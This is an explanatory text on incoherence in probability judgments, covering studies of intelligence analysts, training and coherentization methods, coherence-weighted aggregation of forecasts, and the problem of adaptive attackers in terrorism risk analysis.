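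The noise model has nevertheless done well against a different kind of rival. *Surprising Rationality* describes four experiments that compared it with a quantum probability model, which uses the mathematics of quantum theory to explain how people judge combinations of events. Both models predict exactly which equations of probability theory people's average estimates will satisfy. The quantum model implied that the estimates would satisfy one set of equations, but they deviated from those equations in the specific pattern that the noise model predicts.

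A pattern of this sort is stronger evidence than a general finding of incoherence, because many theories predict that people will be incoherent but few predict by how much. The noise model makes one such prediction about terrorism that could be checked with four questions. On average, the estimates for an attack by Al Qaeda and an attack by others should add up to the same total as the estimates for an attack by either and attacks by both, because each total includes d twice. If the first total were higher, neither overlap nor misreading at a constant rate could explain the excess.

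Costello and Watts's model could produce sums below 1 if it were amended so that people miss what they are looking for more often than they imagine it. If they miss it with probability m when it is present and see it with probability f when it is absent, their judgments of an attack and no attack sum on average to 1 − m + f. With m at 12% and f at 3%, that sum is 0.91, and the judgments of two exclusive parts add up on average to 3 percentage points more than the judgment of their whole. The amended model would still keep the ratio of averages at 2 or less, unless people misread the whole and its parts at different rates.

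## Intelligence analysts and the repair of incoherent forecasts

Intelligence analysts weigh competing explanations for a living, so they might do better than undergraduates. In 2018, Mandel and colleagues tested 50 British analysts for the unpacking effect. Most were new to the job, and all had registered for a training course. On average, the analysts were about 28 years old and had about 14 months' experience.

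### The four tribes

The analysts worked on an invented case in which a detainee came from a region with four tribes, two hostile and two friendly. They knew what share of the population each tribe made up and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, such as being employed or speaking a particular language. They also knew which of the 12 the detainee had. They estimated the probability that the detainee belonged to each tribe in turn, then the probability that the detainee's tribe was friendly and the probability that it was hostile.

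Unlike a terrorism forecast, this problem has an answer that anyone can compute. If the characteristics are independent of one another within each tribe, the correct probabilities are:

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability for the detainee |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda (hostile) | 5% | 8% |
| Bango (friendly) | 20% | 15% |
| Conda (hostile) | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo (friendly) | 45% | 31% |

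Half of the analysts had just learned the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method that American and British intelligence handbooks recommend, and had to use it. The other half used whatever approach they liked. In ACH, the analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis, and then adds up only the ratings of inconsistency. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.

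| Average result | Free choice of approach | ACH | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum for the four tribes | 1.54 | 1.77 | 1 |
| Sum for friendly and hostile | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Error per tribe, as a probability | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0 |

Professionals therefore show the unpacking effect too. Dividing the first row by the second gives unpacking factors of about 1.6 and 1.9. Both are lower than the students' 2.4, but the tasks differ too much to show that analysts are more coherent. The analysts had all the evidence in front of them and answered the four tribe questions one after another, which usually helps coherence. Mandel and colleagues expect worse results in real work, where it is harder to see how one assessment bears on another.

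The scale ran from "impossible" to "absolutely certain", and the same analysts gave answers for "friendly" and "hostile" that summed to about 1. This suggests that they did not mean their numbers only as a ranking.

The ACH group did worse on all three measures, though with 25 people in each group, none of the differences was statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that ACH did not help. It did make analysts better at recognising which characteristics were informative. Their ratings of usefulness had an average correlation of 0.68 with the true values, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But within the ACH group, the analysts who were best at this were hardly more accurate about the tribes.

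ACH's scoring rule may explain this. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support one hypothesis and one strongly contradicts it, while a rival has almost no support and one weak contradiction. ACH ranks the rival higher because its scores leave out supporting evidence. The method also has no step for checking that the probabilities add up.

Both groups did worse than two simple rules would have. Based on the figures in the first table, an analyst who ignored all 12 characteristics and repeated the population shares would have had an average error of about 0.10, and one who gave every tribe 25% would have had an error of about 0.13. The 50 analysts averaged 0.23, compared with 0.33 for random numbers.

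### Conflicting reports

Real evidence rarely comes as exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used vaguer evidence in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. Their 227 participants, who were Canadian graduates rather than analysts, had to decide whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each of the six cases included a background check with a verdict such as "likely", and claims from two informants with reliability ratings.

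ACH again brought no benefit, but this time the probabilities of the two complementary possibilities added up to more than 1. The average excess was 0.13 in the cases with the weakest evidence overall, 0.18 in the middle ones and 0.21 in those with the strongest. In one case, a highly reliable informant said the suspect was a gang member, while the background check and the other informant indicated a street artist. On average, participants gave the first possibility a probability of 0.59 and the second 0.60.

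Karvetski and Mandel conclude that the sum depends on how much evidence there is for the two hypotheses together. This extends the idea that scarce evidence pushes sums below 1, though the formula with a fixed amount of ignorance cannot produce sums above 1. If the same holds for terrorism, the probabilities of an attack and of no attack would add up to less than 1 when sources report nothing and more than 1 when there are many conflicting reports. An agency could not correct both errors by adding a fixed amount to every forecast.

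Some of the incoherence arose because analysts judged equivalent cases inconsistently. The six cases formed three pairs that differed only in which hypothesis each piece of evidence favoured, so analysts should have given the same probabilities within each pair, with the hypotheses switched. Their answers were off by an average of 0.18 in the group without ACH and 0.22 in the group with it.

### Training analysts to count cases

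Training is one possible remedy. Mandel's Canadian trainees worked through a first set of game-show problems, then took a short tutorial on replacing percentages with counts of imaginary cases.

In the earlier example of the intercepted message, an attack occurs in 100 of every 1,000 periods, and the message turns up in 42 of those 100. It also turns up in 18 of the 900 periods without an attack. That makes 60 periods with the message, so the probability of an attack when it appears is 42/60, or 70%, and the probability of no attack is 18/60, or 30%. Someone who draws these counts as a branching diagram can see that the 42 and the 18 make up all 60 periods, so the two probabilities must sum to 1.

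The trainees then solved a second set of problems of the same difficulty:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average sum for the two groups | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Trainees whose answers summed to 1 on all eight problems | 54% | 83% |
| Trainees who always chose the group they had rated likelier | 53% | 83% |

The first two rows could overstate what the trainees learned, because the tutorial told them that the two answers must sum to 100%. But their answers also moved closer to the correct values, and knowing that rule would not ensure this. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice may explain part of the gain. The second test came immediately after the lesson, so it could not show whether the gain lasted, but Mandel cites earlier experiments in which the benefits of similar training lasted for five weeks to three months.

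The training covered only two categories, which had given the analysts in the 2018 study little trouble. They made their large errors with four categories, and Mandel's study did not test whether counting cases would help with four.

### Repairing the numbers afterwards

An agency can also correct judgments after collecting them. Coherentization adjusts a set of judgments as little as possible so that they obey the rules of probability, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared changes.

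The invented forecaster gave 0.14 to an attack by Al Qaeda, 0.10 to an attack by others and 0.10 to any attack. If a, b and w are the repaired values, the task is to minimise

(a − 0.14)² + (b − 0.10)² + (w − 0.10)², subject to a + b = w.

The parts exceed the whole by 0.14. Lowering either part by 0.01 closes the gap by 0.01, and so does raising the whole by 0.01. Because squaring penalises large changes more than small ones, the cheapest repair divides the work equally, with each number moving by a third of 0.14, or about 0.047:

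| Judgment | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by Al Qaeda | 0.14 | 0.093 |
| Attack by others | 0.10 | 0.053 |
| Any attack | 0.10 | 0.147 |

The repair removes the sure loss from betting and guarantees a gain in accuracy. The forecasts' total error is the sum of the squared differences between each forecast and its outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. As long as the parts are mutually exclusive, the repair lowers this error by about 0.0065 whether Al Qaeda attacks, others attack or nobody does.

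The gain is guaranteed but small. If Al Qaeda attacks, the total squared error falls only from 1.560 to 1.553. An individual forecast can also get worse. In a year without an attack, 0.147 is a worse forecast of "any attack" than 0.10. The equal split assumes that all three answers are equally trustworthy. An agency with good records of attacks in general, but few for particular groups, might prefer to keep the forecast of "any attack" near 0.10 and lower the other two.

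For the four tribes, the rule was that the probabilities must sum to 1. Answers of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, for example, become 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. Mandel and colleagues applied this repair to each analyst's answers and then averaged the results across all 50:

| Stage | Mean absolute error | Reduction from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.23 | |
| After coherentizing | 0.15 | 35% |
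| After coherentizing and averaging | 0.09 | 61% |

Coherentizing thus accounts for somewhat more than half of the improvement. Dividing each answer by the analyst's total worked slightly better, with an error of 0.13 before averaging.

The 61% improvement is less impressive when compared with simple baselines. Coherentizing random numbers reduced their error from 0.33 to 0.21, about the same proportion as for the analysts' forecasts, because four numbers that sum to far more than 1 are mostly too high and nearly any cut helps. Averaging many random sets then brings the probability for every tribe close to 25%, for an error of about 0.13. The analysts' final error of 0.09 is hardly better than the 0.10 that an analyst could have got by copying the population shares.

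Still, the averaged answers contained some knowledge. Averaging the answers of more analysts steadily improved the ranking of the tribes, while averaging random numbers did not. Small groups achieved most of the reduction in error, and after the third analyst, each further analyst made no significant difference.

### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

The size of the repair can also serve as a measure of how far to trust each forecaster. Mandel and colleagues took the square root of the sum of the squared changes as the distance from coherence, and gave each person the weight

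weight = e^(−5 × distance).

A perfectly coherent person has a weight of 1. The invented forecaster's distance is about 0.081, which gives a weight of 0.67. An analyst who answered 50% for all four tribes would have a distance of 0.5 and a weight of 0.08. In the 2018 study, however, this weighting did slightly worse than a plain average.

Coherence weighting has done better elsewhere. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed two earlier data sets. In the first, taken from *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, a 2013 paper by Mandel, Karvetski and others, 58 students judged whether general-knowledge statements were true. Weighting their judgments by coherence reduced error by up to 21.4% compared with equal weights. In the second, 2,858 people used statistics to work out probabilities about two species of turtle, and the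 reduction was up to 38.0%. These are the best results among many combinations of formula and group size, so a new user should expect smaller reductions.

Collins and colleagues give two reasons why the method can work. In the turtle problems, people needed the rules of probability to reach the right answer, so coherence was part of the skill. In the general-knowledge questions, coherence was a sign of knowledge. Someone who knows that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon will assign a probability of 1 to Armstrong, 0 to Buzz Aldrin and 1 to "Armstrong or Aldrin", which is coherent even if they never think about additivity.

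That second reason seems weaker for terrorism, because no honest expert is certain who will attack next year. But large-scale tests on other kinds of forecasts are encouraging. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* used nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 American presidential election, and found that weighting improved accuracy. In *Developing and Validating a Method of Coherence-Based Judgment Aggregation*, which included volunteers from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, selecting only the most coherent people was the best of the methods based on differences between forecasters, but a purely statistical method that ignored those differences did better.

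Weighting people by coherence can also give too much influence to those whose answers are uninformative or confidently wrong. In the turtle data, four participants answered 50% to everything, which happened to be coherent. When the weighting very strongly favored coherence, they dominated some of the averages and made large groups less accurate than smaller ones.

### Asking for forecasts

The simplest lesson for anyone who collects expert forecasts is to ask for the probabilities of an event and its parts on the same page. Forecasters can then notice if they have given a part a higher probability than the whole. The questions should also make the parts mutually exclusive, for instance by asking who will carry out the first attack of the year.

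However, Collins and colleagues found that coherence weighting worked better on the general-knowledge questions when related questions were far apart. The distance made it hard for people to make their answers agree on purpose, so those who were coherent more often knew the answer. Spacing therefore makes sense for an organisation that has many forecasters and plans to weight them by coherence, but a small team whose individual answers matter should see related questions together.

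Even when the questions were adjacent, the analysts' answers totalled 1.54, so someone needs to check the sums before the numbers go into a budget or a risk model. If the sums are wrong, it is better to ask the forecaster about them before applying the formula, because the forecaster may remember why one answer was high. The agency should also keep the original answers, because no one can tell from the corrected ones (0.093, 0.053 and 0.147 for the invented forecaster) that the forecaster once thought a part likelier than the whole.

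Totals built from different numbers of categories should not be compared. If experts overstate every category by 3 percentage points, a team that adds up two kinds of attack will overstate the total by 6 points, and a team that adds up eight will overstate it by 24. The second team would appear to face a greater threat only because its list is longer. Similarly, if an agency splits "other groups" into four named groups, its total may rise from one year to the next even though the threat has not changed.

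### Attackers who adapt

Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that even coherent and well-calibrated forecasts can lead to bad decisions. When forecasts are well calibrated, events given a probability of 30%, for example, happen about 30% of the time. Their reason is that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can learn about the defences and even about the forecasts.

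In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, and carries out the middle one. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker learned it. If the attacker instead chooses whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed, any ranking turns out to be right, even a random one.

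Secrecy does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another invented example, both sides believe that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. The attacker wants only to succeed. What the defender should expect depends on what the attacker can find out first:

| What the attacker can learn in advance | Probability of attack A | Probability of attack B | Probability of neither |
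|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether B would succeed | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Whether each would succeed | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

Every row sums to 1, so the defender cannot use a coherence check to decide which row to use. The choice of row affects which defence saves more lives. Without protection, a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can save either 900,000 of them at one target or 800,000 at whichever target the attacker chooses. If the attacker can learn nothing decisive, concentrating on B saves 540,000 lives on average and splitting the defences saves 480,000. If the attacker can find out whether an attack on B would succeed, concentrating on B still saves 540,000, but splitting saves 576,000.

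Brown and Cox advise defenders to hedge against what attackers might know, and to invest in systems that keep working or recover quickly after any attack. They also doubt that experts can predict attackers' behaviour at all, citing research in which expert forecasts of political events did slightly worse than random guesses. This doubt is too sweeping when applied to intelligence work. Mandel cites a study he co-wrote, which found that strategic intelligence forecasts were well calibrated and good at separating events that happened from those that did not.

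The objection about adaptation is harder to dismiss, but it counts against using a single fixed forecast, not against coherence. Forecasters could give separate probabilities for each defence the government might choose. For each defence, the probabilities of A, B and neither should sum to 1, but the probability of A can differ between defences without incoherence.
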